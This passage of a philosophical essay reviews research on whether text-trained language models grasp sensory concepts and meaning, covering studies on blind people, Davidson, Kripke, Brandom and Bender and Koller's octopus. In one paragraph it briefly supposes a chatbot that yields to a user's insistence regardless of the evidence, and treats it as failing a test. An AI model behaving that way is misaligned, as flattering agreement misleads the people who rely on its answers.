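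Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They compared how often each pair of animals ended up in the same pile in the two groups. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a pile of white animals (polar bear, sheep and swan) and a pile of pink ones (pig and flamingo), but the blind group's results showed no such piles.

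The low figure for colour is surprising because colour was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people agreed much more on names for their colour piles than for their shape piles. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. They know that a bat is a mammal and that it flies, so they give it a mammal's skin and a bird's shape. This works badly for colour, since a swan and a polar bear have little in common except being white. It also leaves some gaps in what they know about size. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that in the same study both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

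A later study by Kim and others tested whether blind people understand how colour works, as distinct from knowing which colour goes with which object. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the sighted. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and neither expected this of two books. They also reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that supplies power. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts reviews other research showing that many blind people know red is closer to orange than to green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age, like sighted people, judge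 red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

Locke was therefore wrong about most of what there is to know about colour, though none of these results addresses what yellow looks like. The results also don't apply directly to a text-only model, which lacks the body and other senses that blind people have. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants mimed animals and large objects less often than sighted participants did, but there was no such difference for things people can pick up and use. Blind people's knowledge of these things comes partly from handling them, as when they peel a banana.

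Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and only one object in each pair had a use for many colours. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave that object more colours. Individual blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's correlation with individual blind or sighted people was about 0.5. For the size of the difference within each pair, GPT-4 correlated more strongly with the blind group (0.60) than with the sighted group (0.23, too low to rule out chance). We would expect this if GPT-4 and the blind participants both relied on language, though the researchers think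 they used it in partly different ways. Blind participants explained their answers by what the maker wanted, for example to catch a child's eye. GPT-4 may have reasoned about makers' intentions too, or it may have had so much text to draw on that it didn't need to.

### What text-trained models learn about the senses

Well before ChatGPT, researchers were asking how much models could learn about colour from text. In 2021, Abdou and others compared how language models such as BERT arranged colour words internally with how people perceive the colours, and found a partial match. The models had been trained only on text, in which "orange" tends to share more contexts with "red" than "green" does.

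In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) extended the question to hearing and taste. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of two stimuli, along with three sample ratings from people, and asked how similar the stimuli were from 0 to 1. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the results with people's judgements.

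| Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

A lower figure doesn't always mean the model failed. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two halves, the halves agreed at 0.90 for pitch and only 0.46 for consonants, and GPT-4 matched the human ratings about as well as the halves matched each other on both. The pitch and consonant ratings were also new, so the models can't have read them in training, while the other four sets came from published research.

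The result for pitch shows what a model can gain from reading. Musicians number notes in semitones, with a formula that converts a frequency *f* in hertz to a pitch *p*:

*p* = 12 log₂(*f*/440) + 69

A tone of 440 hertz is number 69 and a tone of 880 hertz is number 81, which is 12 semitones, or an octave, higher. Two notes generally sound less alike the further apart they are, but Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as unusually similar. The models' ratings also had a peak at exactly 12 semitones. The models had never heard a note, but they could have learned about octaves from the many books on music theory.

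The result for colour is harder to interpret, because the prompts gave colours as codes such as #FF0000, which stands for full red with no green or blue. A model can work out from the digits alone that two codes are close, but not what the colours are called. When Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 name 330 colours in English and in Russian, it separated *sinij* (blue) from *golubój* (light blue) in Russian, as Russian speakers do, although the codes were the same in both languages. However, turquoise was its most common name for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

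Xu and colleagues covered far more words. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini each rate 4,442 English words four times, on the same 18 scales that thousands of people had already used to rate them. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or how exciting a word is, didn't concern any particular sense or movement. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience "flower" by smelling, and five concerned parts of the body, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand or arm. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another.

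| Type of scale | Cases in which a model fell no further from people than people did from one another |
| --- | --- |
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that results were worst for movement either because people seldom write down how they move or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. They also point out that learning from text is inefficient, since GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

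These ratings measure something narrower than the word "grounding" in the study's title suggests. A model that gave "flower" the same smell rating as people do would know how much smell matters to people's idea of flowers. It could still know very little about the smell itself, and the rating would not show whether the model had ever experienced a smell.

### Whether training on images made the difference

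Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to training on images. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that the correlation with people's ratings for vision rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. In the published version, GPT-4 tended to improve more on scales more closely related to vision, and this relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26 per cent when the study compared Gemini, which trained on images, with PaLM, which did not.

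That is weak evidence about the effect of training on images, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 is a text model. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues and Marjieh and colleagues treat GPT-4 as having learned from images too. GPT-3.5 had also done unusually badly on vision, which left more room for improvement.

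Other comparisons cast doubt on the role of images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had improved by about as much on pitch and taste as on colour, and they credit better training on text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's sensory ratings were closer to human ratings than GPT-4o's were, although OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to handle text, images and sound together. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images may well help, but testing this requires training two networks that differ only in whether their training includes images.

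More recent models do well when asked directly about the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models generally did better.

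In another experiment, the models listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more associated words than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The researchers sorted the answers into four types and compared how often each type came up for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

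The models evidently have some of the information that they leave out of their lists. In Google's Gemma models, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features that tracked sensory and social content, and amplifying these features made the models list more properties of that kind. It is less clear why the models don't use this information as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues interpret the difference as a different way of grounding concepts. But developers train models to give helpful, general answers, so when a model lists synonyms for "art", its answer may reflect that training as much as its concepts.

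### Cameras, robots and simulators

Jelinek and colleagues expect the next step to come from systems that sense and act. When perception and representation work together in such a system, they say, it has a "first-machine perspective", a condition they call Artificial Subjectivity. The system must be able to keep revising what it has learned through continuing contact with its surroundings, so adding a camera to an existing model isn't enough. They state explicitly that this is a functional threshold, which doesn't imply felt experience or produce meaning. Some existing systems come close enough to this threshold to be worth comparing.

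Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video to predict how a scene will develop. Its developers then trained it further on 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the desired outcome, it predicts the results of various movements, makes the most promising one, looks again and repeats. In laboratories it had not encountered in training, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Its performance depended on the camera's position, though, and the researchers had to try several positions to find one that worked well.

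This counts as perception because the arm's next movement depends on where the cup is now. But it isn't quite Artificial Subjectivity. V-JEPA 2 updates its estimate of the scene after every movement, but its failures don't change what it learned in training, so a robot that repeatedly dropped the same cup wouldn't get better at holding it.

There is even less reason to credit a simulator with a standpoint. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and redraws it 24 times a second as a user moves through it. Each frame shows the scene from a particular point, but that point exists only in the generated scene, and the system isn't located there or anywhere else it can sense. A convincing picture of falling water also doesn't show that a network has learned the physical laws involved.

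One test for a standpoint would put two robots running the same model on opposite sides of a bowl. Each should represent the ladle as on its own left or right, and should expect its view to change when it moves but not when the other robot does. Many robot vacuum cleaners would pass a simple version of this test because they keep a map of the flat that marks their own position, yet hardly anyone thinks of them as subjects. Requiring the system to keep revising what it has learned would rule out most of them. Even with that requirement, "subjectivity" is a misleading word for something that the people who proposed it say need not involve experience.

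### Whether understanding requires experience

The mathematician Roger Penrose has argued that, in ordinary usage, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires some awareness. The best-known argument on the same side is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. To people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following rules for manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding, however good the results.

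Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), defend the opposite view. They distinguish structural meaning, the organised relations among concepts, from phenomenal access to meaning, the conscious experience of it. In their view, a system understands if it is sensitive to the structure and can extend it coherently to new cases, whether or not it is conscious. When Mary sees red, she gains a new kind of access to something she already understood, but no additional meaning.

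Their main example is the mathematical idea of a group, which Évariste Galois helped introduce in the nineteenth century. Once mathematicians had defined it, it had many consequences that none of them had thought of yet, so the structure doesn't depend on anyone's experience of it. They also point out that people often speak without consciously composing their sentences. They then model meaning with the mathematics of quantum theory, but the distinction between structure and access doesn't depend on that model.

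The example of groups shows that there can be truths nobody has thought of, but an unread theorem isn't a case of understanding. To conclude that a machine understands, they have to assume that responding correctly to the structure is enough, which Searle denied. They make a similar assumption, which Penrose would not grant, when they argue that a system which reproduces all the relevant behaviour can't be merely simulating understanding. They say there is no independent standard for it to fail "once meaning is understood structurally rather than phenomenally".

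Their answer to the Chinese Room is also weaker than it looks. They agree with Searle that neither the man nor the whole room understands Chinese, because the rulebook is too primitive to contain a model of the language's meaning. But we could replace the rulebook with the billions of numbers in a language model and, given enough time, have the man do the arithmetic by hand. He still wouldn't understand Chinese. To say that something in the room now does, they have to credit the whole system, a reply Searle considered and rejected.

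Searle's argument shows that a conscious person can carry out a process without understanding what it is about. It doesn't show that understanding requires only the addition of experience, since the man in the room already has experience and still doesn't understand. If he lacks a connection between the symbols and the things they stand for, then sensors or a different history might supply it. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi think people already supply this connection to language models by writing about what they see and touch, and so act as the models' senses. Floridi and colleagues regard this as borrowing the connection from people. Either side could be right whether or not the model feels anything.

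One way to test whether understanding requires experience is to look for what goes wrong without it. Some people are born unable to feel pain. A doctor with this condition could learn where appendicitis hurts, which drugs relieve the pain and how frightened patients tend to be, and could treat them well. If she made mistakes that other doctors don't, a study could find them, and the same study could be run on a machine. If she made none, it would be odd to say that she didn't understand appendicitis, although she still wouldn't know what it feels like. Anyone who insists that a machine with the same abilities doesn't understand appendicitis, purely because it feels nothing, would need a reason that doesn't apply to her.

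She does have other experiences, and one might argue that understanding anything requires a subject to whom things matter. That claim implies nothing about what diagnoses a machine will make, so no test of them could refute it. A patient who wants someone who knows how he feels may still reasonably care whether it is true.

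## Deciding whether and how meaning depends on other people

Most philosophers would agree that meaning is social in some sense. English speakers got the word "soup" from earlier English speakers, and nobody can make it mean "Tuesday" just by deciding to. But people who call meaning social hold different views, and a machine could easily meet the requirements of one view while being unable to meet those of another.

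The mildest view is that words got their meanings from what people did with them. A language model's words meet this condition because its training text comes from that same history of use. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge held that speakers can also borrow a word's reference from people who know more about the thing. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, goes much further and argues that nobody could mean or think anything without having communicated with someone else. On Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, we can say that a person means something by a word only by comparing them with a community. Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people keep track of. In the PRMO framework, meaning arises between subjects who attend to the same object.

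These views differ even about the woman who eats alone and thinks her soup is too hot. Davidson would allow that she means something by it because she has talked with other people before, but anyone who ties meaning to shared attention has to explain why her past counts. An assessor of a machine must also decide whether that history has to be the machine's own.

### Two people and a cow

Davidson starts with a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. The dog would respond the same way if the air near its ears vibrated as it does when the bell rings, or if the right nerves fired, even with no bell present. These nearer causes are better candidates for what the dog is responding to, because a bell can ring without the dog hearing it. The same problem arises with a child who says "table" when there is a table in the room. We pick out the bell and the table as the causes because we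 ourselves group bells together and tables together, which is a fact about us. Davidson thinks that for a creature considered alone there is no right answer about what it is responding to, not just that the answer is hard to discover.

Davidson's solution is to add a second creature. He calls this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating a distant object from two positions. In *Externalisms*, he imagines two creatures that can both see cows, one of which says "Cow" and the other "Vache". We can call them Ann and Benoît and place them on opposite sides of a field. Here are some of the causes of what they say.

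| Cause | Leads to Ann's "Cow" | Leads to Benoît's "Vache" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cow's mother | yes | yes |
| The cow | yes | yes |
| Light entering Ann's eyes | yes | no |
| Light entering Benoît's eyes | no | yes |
| Activity in Ann's brain | yes | no |
| Activity in Benoît's brain | no | yes |

The two chains of causes meet at the cow, so Davidson takes the cow to be what Ann and Benoît are both responding to. They must also notice each other. Ann comes to connect Benoît's word "Vache" with cows, and he comes to connect her word "Cow" with them.

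Suppose the farmer puts a plywood cow in the field. Ann sees it from the front and says "Cow". Benoît sees the edge of a board and says nothing. The two have agreed so often before that the difference stands out, and Davidson thinks this allows for the idea that one of them is wrong. But the difference doesn't require that idea, because an onlooker could still describe Ann as disposed to say "Cow" to cows and plywood alike, and Benoît as disposed to say "Vache" only to cows. Two lionesses hunting a gazelle also watch it and each other, but Davidson doesn't credit them with thoughts. Ann has to be able to think that she took a board for a cow, and he holds that she can do this only if she and Benoît can tell each other what they think. He admits that how a learner gets from such differences to the idea of error is "probably beyond our powers to tell".

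### Why it might take two to be wrong

Davidson argues in three steps that thought requires communication. He first says that beliefs come in networks, since nobody could believe that a cat went up an oak without believing a good deal else about cats and trees. He then argues that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false. He uses surprise as evidence. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised only if he notices that what he believed differs from what he believes now. Finally, Davidson claims that only a creature with language can have the concept of a belief.

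Davidson admitted he had no proof of the last step and offered an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground can see which direction an object is in, but he can't work out how far away it is because he can't move to compare the view from a second place. Davidson suggested that a creature similarly needs a second point of view to grasp that the world may differ from what it takes the world to be.

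He did describe one outward sign that someone has the idea of error, which is a willingness to change their mind because the change fits further observations rather than because other people disagree. This is a useful test for a chatbot. If a user insists that the animal in a photograph is a bull, a chatbot that would agree whatever the photograph showed fails the test, because it is responding only to the user's disagreement.

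Davidson was reluctant to attribute thought to machines. He wrote that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. A better explanation is that people with that desire built it, which doesn't require the missile to have the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature has. His reasoning is less persuasive for a system that can discuss the aeroplane, the law of war and the flaws in its own last answer.

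### Whether one thinker would be enough

In the table of causes, Ann and Benoît share the cow's mother as well as the cow. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, makes this objection with two people watching the news. The screen, the signal in the cable, the studio and the events in the report are all shared causes of their reactions. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that choosing the nearest shared cause doesn't help, because that would be the light in front of the screen.

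In practice we assume that Ann means the cow because the cow is what we would notice. Ludwig argues that Davidson can't rely on this, since what people notice is a fact about their minds, and Davidson wanted to explain how minds come to be about anything. We would also be assuming that whoever we are interpreting notices the same things we do. That is reasonable with other people but riskier with an animal that lives by smell or, one could add, a network that takes in only text.

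Ludwig also thinks that one person can supply both points of view. Suppose a walker sees what looks like a man on a hillside and two minutes later, from closer up, sees a tree in the same spot. Since a man can't turn into a tree, the walker has to give up one of the two beliefs. If the walker has the concept of a false belief, it would be useful here even with nobody else present. Other critics have asked why animals should lack the idea of an objective world merely because they lack language, an objection that the review *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* repeats.

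Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, revises the argument to defend it. She separates the question of how far away the relevant cause is from the question of which aspect of it matters, such as the whole cow, its colour or its shape. Two creatures reacting side by side can't settle which aspect matters. Speakers have to settle it themselves by treating some uses of a word as correct and others as mistakes, so they need the idea of error before their words can mean anything definite. She argues that someone who had always been alone could never have acquired that idea.

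Verheggen's example is a solitary woman who returns to a blackberry bush and finds no berries. She may conclude that something has eaten them or that this is a different bush, and either conclusion will be right as far as she is concerned. If two people disagree about the bush, neither person's conclusion settles the question. *Triangulation* (2021), a blog post that quotes the example from Verheggen's book with Robert Myers, responds by giving the woman a map of the wood with the distances in paces. Her two explanations now lead to different predictions, which she can check, and she may later find that she chose wrongly. A companion would have only the same map and bushes to go on.

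The post seems right about this. If the woman decides that she is at the same bush as last week, and then finds the basket she left there under a different bush, she was wrong despite her decision. Verheggen could answer that the basket is evidence against the woman only if her earlier thought was about one particular bush, and that the problem was to explain what could make it about that bush.

Ludwig's later paper takes up that problem with a thought experiment in which sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island combine by chance into an exact copy of a living person. The copy, Robin, has never met anyone, but she gathers berries, builds a shelter and lays out stones to spell HELP. We would naturally interpret her as we would any castaway. Perhaps her behaviour also fits some wildly different interpretation, so that nothing settles what she is thinking. In that case the same will be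 true of Friday, another such copy on the far side of the island. Ludwig sees no reason why the two odd interpretations should stop working once Robin and Friday meet and start arguing about berries, so adding a second person wouldn't settle what either of them is thinking.

Verheggen replies that Ludwig is comparing patterns of behaviour from the outside, and that nobody can interpret either Robin or the pair without interacting with them. This protects the argument, but it would also mean that no record of a model's conversations, however long, could show whether the model means anything. The assessor would have to talk with the model and judge by how the conversation went, even though people who talk with chatbots easily come to feel understood.

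Davidson has given a good account of how people usually find out what someone's words are about, and perhaps of how children learn that they can be wrong, but he hasn't established that there is no other way. Ludwig suggests that if we credit Robin with both language and thought, Davidson could still keep nearly all of his view by requiring only that a speaker be able to talk with others, not that the speaker has done so. This difference matters a great deal for language models, because a freshly installed copy of a model may have the ability but has no past conversations of its own, unless people's ratings of its answers during training count. Verheggen insists on past conversations, though she allows that a speaker can mean table by "table" without ever having discussed a table, as long as some of the speaker's other words got their meanings through conversation.

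### Triangulation in the PRMO paper

Jelinek and colleagues also say that meaning comes from triangulation, which they describe as a relation between a human subject, an object or situation, and other subjects. They cite Gabriel but not Davidson, and they don't argue that one person would not be enough. Davidson does, but his argument doesn't fit their framework well. In the framework, a language model has representations without meaning. Davidson holds that a creature that has never communicated has no beliefs, so he couldn't accept representations without meaning, at least where those representations are beliefs. Jelinek and colleagues also hold that meaning involves experience, but how things feel plays no part in Davidson's argument.

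The PRMO paper adds an argument about disagreement, that people keep a word attached to the same object through "an agreement to disagree" and without reaching consensus. Two diners can argue about whether the soup is too salty while still talking about the same soup. Davidson had made a related point, that two people can disagree only if they have the same proposition in mind. If one diner also denied that the soup was liquid, edible or in a bowl, the other would wonder what he was talking about. Disagreement therefore requires a good deal of agreement, which is presumably why Jelinek and colleagues call it "structured".

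They also hold that meaning always stays open to dispute, because concepts never fully capture the Real. That may be true of "too salty". But people can use a thermometer to settle whether the soup is above 70 degrees, and "70 degrees" keeps its meaning afterwards. It seems enough for meaning that people could find out they were wrong.

### Plus, quus and the clock

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) approaches the subject through rules. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1000, continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher's examples don't rule out this continuation, since any finite list fits many rules. A second rule for applying the first wouldn't help, because the pupil could misapply that too.

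Kripke turned this into a puzzle about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another operation, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both operations. The last column of the table gives a third operation, the clock-face addition modulo 113 that Beckmann and Queloz discuss.

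| Sum | Plus | Quus | Clock addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 35 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 12 |

Her disposition to answer 125 does not explain why she counts as meaning addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. A boy who regularly forgets to carry the 1 would answer 115, and we say that he adds badly, not that he means something else by "plus". We can predict someone's answer from a disposition, but Kripke wanted to know what makes an answer correct. On the view he draws from Wittgenstein, no fact about the person alone makes it correct. We say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her by the community's standard.

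Researchers can find out what a network computes by looking inside it, but they need some other source for what it ought to compute. They know the procedure used by the small network that learned clock addition, so they know that it isn't computing quus. But the procedure doesn't make 12 the correct answer to 68 + 57, because the same answer would be a mistake if someone had sold the network as a pocket calculator. Training penalised the network for departing from clock addition, but that doesn't settle the standard either. It covered only part of the 12,769 possible pairs, and a vast number of other operations match clock addition on those pairs and differ on the rest.

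Language models do surprisingly well by Kripke's standard, because their use of words agrees with the community's over an enormous range. Davidson would take this as a sign that agreement alone is too weak a standard. A field of sunflowers turns to face the sun in near-perfect agreement without following any rule, and adding more sunflowers wouldn't change that. He also thought the standard too strict, since a Sherpa speaker and an English speaker could learn to understand each other while each kept to his own language. Verheggen adds that Kripke takes the community's agreement as a brute fact and never explains why it should make anything correct.

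Wittgenstein also asked whether someone could have a language that nobody else could understand. He imagined a diarist who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation, and who can check a new entry only against his own impression that the sensation is the same. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," Wittgenstein wrote, which means that we can't talk about "right" here. The argument is strongest for sensations and much weaker for blackberry bushes, which the diarist could go back and look at. It also doesn't obviously apply to a network's internal code, since other people can read parts of it with probes.

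### Commitments that others track

In Kripke's account, a community compares its members' answers. In Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), people also hold one another to what they have said. Suppose a waiter says that the soup is vegan. This commits him to there being no cream in it, permits his customers to repeat the claim, and obliges him to give a reason if they challenge it. Each customer keeps score of what the waiter is committed to and what he is entitled to claim. Tom takes the waiter's word and feels entitled to tell a friend that the soup is vegan. Maya saw the cook stir in butter, so she counts the waiter as committed to the claim but not entitled to it. When she mentions the butter, he has to withdraw the claim or explain why the soup is vegan despite what she saw. For Brandom, the meaning of "vegan" lies in what calling something vegan commits people to, what entitles them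 to say it and what it rules out.

A parrot that squawked "vegan" at the right pots would be reliable, but it would not be asserting anything, because it would not understand what follows from calling something vegan. Language models do much better, since they can usually work out that vegan soup contains no butter and say which other claims would conflict with that label. They are less able to be bound by their claims. A chatbot without a record of earlier conversations may tell Tom one thing and Maya the opposite, with no way of noticing. In 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline, rather than the chatbot, responsible for what the chatbot had said.

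Brandom's account is awkward as a test because commitments depend partly on how people treat one another. If everyone began holding chatbots to their word, would the chatbots' words start to mean something? That can't depend entirely on how we treat them, since there is little point in holding something to a promise it can't keep track of. An assessor can at least check whether a system keeps track of its own commitments and other people's, and whether it withdraws a claim once someone removes the grounds for it.

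### The case for meaning without other people

All of these accounts involve a second person somewhere, and many philosophers think that is a mistake. For example, someone who infers "the soup is hot" from "the soup is hot and salty", and who uses "and" to combine two separate claims into one, seems to mean *and* by the word. It is hard to think what else meaning *and* could require, and she can do all this without anyone else. Conceptual-role accounts extend this idea to other words. On these accounts, "soup" means what it does to someone because she connects it with liquids, bowls and spoons in certain ways, and would infer that soup will spill if its bowl tips over.

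Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes from the relations among internal states. They therefore think we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its design, training text or training goal.

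This account has a lot in its favour. It explains how people can understand "perpetual motion machine" although none has ever existed, and how two names for Venus can differ in meaning. Researchers can also test it, and some results so far are encouraging, since models trained on text relate colours and musical notes to one another much as people do. A conceptual-role theorist could also accept that someone who had lived alone from birth had thoughts about weather and firewood, if he could reason well about them.

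A familiar objection is that the same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject, as the same equations fit planets and electric charges. Piantadosi and Hill can treat this as a problem about reference, which they consider only part of meaning. Verheggen would say that the problem isn't limited to reference, because something has to determine what internal states mean in the first place.

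Mistakes are a more serious difficulty. Many cooks, and presumably models trained on their books, infer from "I seared the meat" that the juices are sealed in. Is this inference part of what "sear" means to them, or is it a false belief about searing? If every inference contributes to the meaning, then a cook who learns the truth about the juices now means something different by "sear". If only some inferences contribute, something has to determine which ones. This is Kripke's puzzle again, and Brandom solves it by letting other people determine which inferences count. A conceptual-role theorist can reply that sameness of meaning is a matter of degree, and that two people understand each other if their concepts are similar enough. That fits ordinary conversation quite well, but an assessor would have to decide how similar the concepts must be for the purpose at hand.

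A different argument against the social accounts is that thought has content before language exists, so words get their meanings from the thoughts speakers want to convey. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and barks up into its branches, although the cat swerved at the last moment and climbed a maple. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same oak. The question seems to have no answer, and he doubts that the dog has a belief at all. Ludwig replies that our concepts may be too fine-grained to match the dog's mind. There may be several adequate ways to put the dog's belief into English, just as we can state a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit without making it any less real.

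In *Language and thought are not the same thing* (2016), Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley discuss people with global aphasia, who can hardly produce or understand any language after brain damage. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and think about what another person is thinking. They had all learned to talk before their injuries, so Davidson could accept these cases. But the cases are evidence against the view that having a thought consists in using language.

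This view may be harder for a language model to satisfy, even though it drops the requirement of other people. A dog or a baby has thoughts about food before it has any words for it, but a language model started with the words. To credit a model with meaning, someone who holds this view would have to show that its internal states have content of their own, for instance through what training selected them for. They would also have to show that the model produces a sentence to get a reader to believe something, and not only because such sentences are common in its training text.

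### Choosing an account

The best account to use depends partly on why someone is asking. If nurses are going to act on a model's report that a patient is "stable", it matters whether the model uses the word as they do and withdraws it when the readings change. Kripke's or Brandom's account suits that purpose, and the nurses don't need to settle whether Robin is possible. If the question is whether a model has any thoughts of its own, the assessment has to address the dispute between Davidson and his opponents. In either case, an assessment should name the account it uses, because a system could easily meet the requirement in one row of this table and fail the one in the next.

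| Account | What fixes meaning | What a machine would have to do | Evidence that would bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangulation, as Verheggen defends it | Past communication with someone about shared objects, including disagreements that neither could settle alone | Have a history of such exchanges, and grasp that it can be wrong | Records of its past exchanges; whether it changes its answers for new observations and not for mere pressure; on her view, also the experience of talking with it |
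| Ability to communicate, the weaker version that Ludwig suggests | Being able to speak with others and interpret them | Have the ability, with or without a history | Tests with unfamiliar speakers and objects |
| PRMO | A shared orientation of subjects towards an object, which leaves room for disagreement | Be a subject with experience, which current models are not according to Jelinek and colleagues | Evidence of experience, for which there is no accepted test; whether it keeps to the same object through a disagreement |
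| Kripke's Wittgenstein | Agreement with a community that checks and corrects its members | Use words as the community does, in new cases as well as old ones | Comparison with people's usage on cases outside its training; whether people accept its usage as correct |
| Brandom's scorekeeping | What a claim commits people to, what entitles them to it and what it rules out | Take on commitments, track other people's and withdraw claims it can't defend | Consistency within and between conversations; what it does when someone challenges its grounds; who answers for its claims |
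| Conceptual role | Relations among internal states and the inferences they support | Have internal relations similar enough to those among human concepts | Probes and interventions on its internal states; tests of inference with unfamiliar combinations |
| Thought before language | Thoughts that already have content, and the intention to convey them | Have contentful states that don't depend on its words, and use words to convey them | The history of selection behind its internal states; whether it chooses its words according to what the reader already believes |

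## Checking whether a model's words refer to things

Most philosophers agree that reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about, is a large part of meaning. Reference is more manageable than meaning as a whole because an assessor can examine it one word at a time. If a chatbot writes "Peano was Italian", it has produced either a sentence about a particular mathematician, which could be true or false, or only marks that readers take to be about him.

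### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument for the second view is a story about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and message each other through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

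Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similarly worded messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she gives the reply its meaning herself. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because it can't connect the word "sticks" with sticks. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

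The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (marks, sounds or gestures) and something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on form.
3. Form alone gives too little information for a learner to work out the relation.

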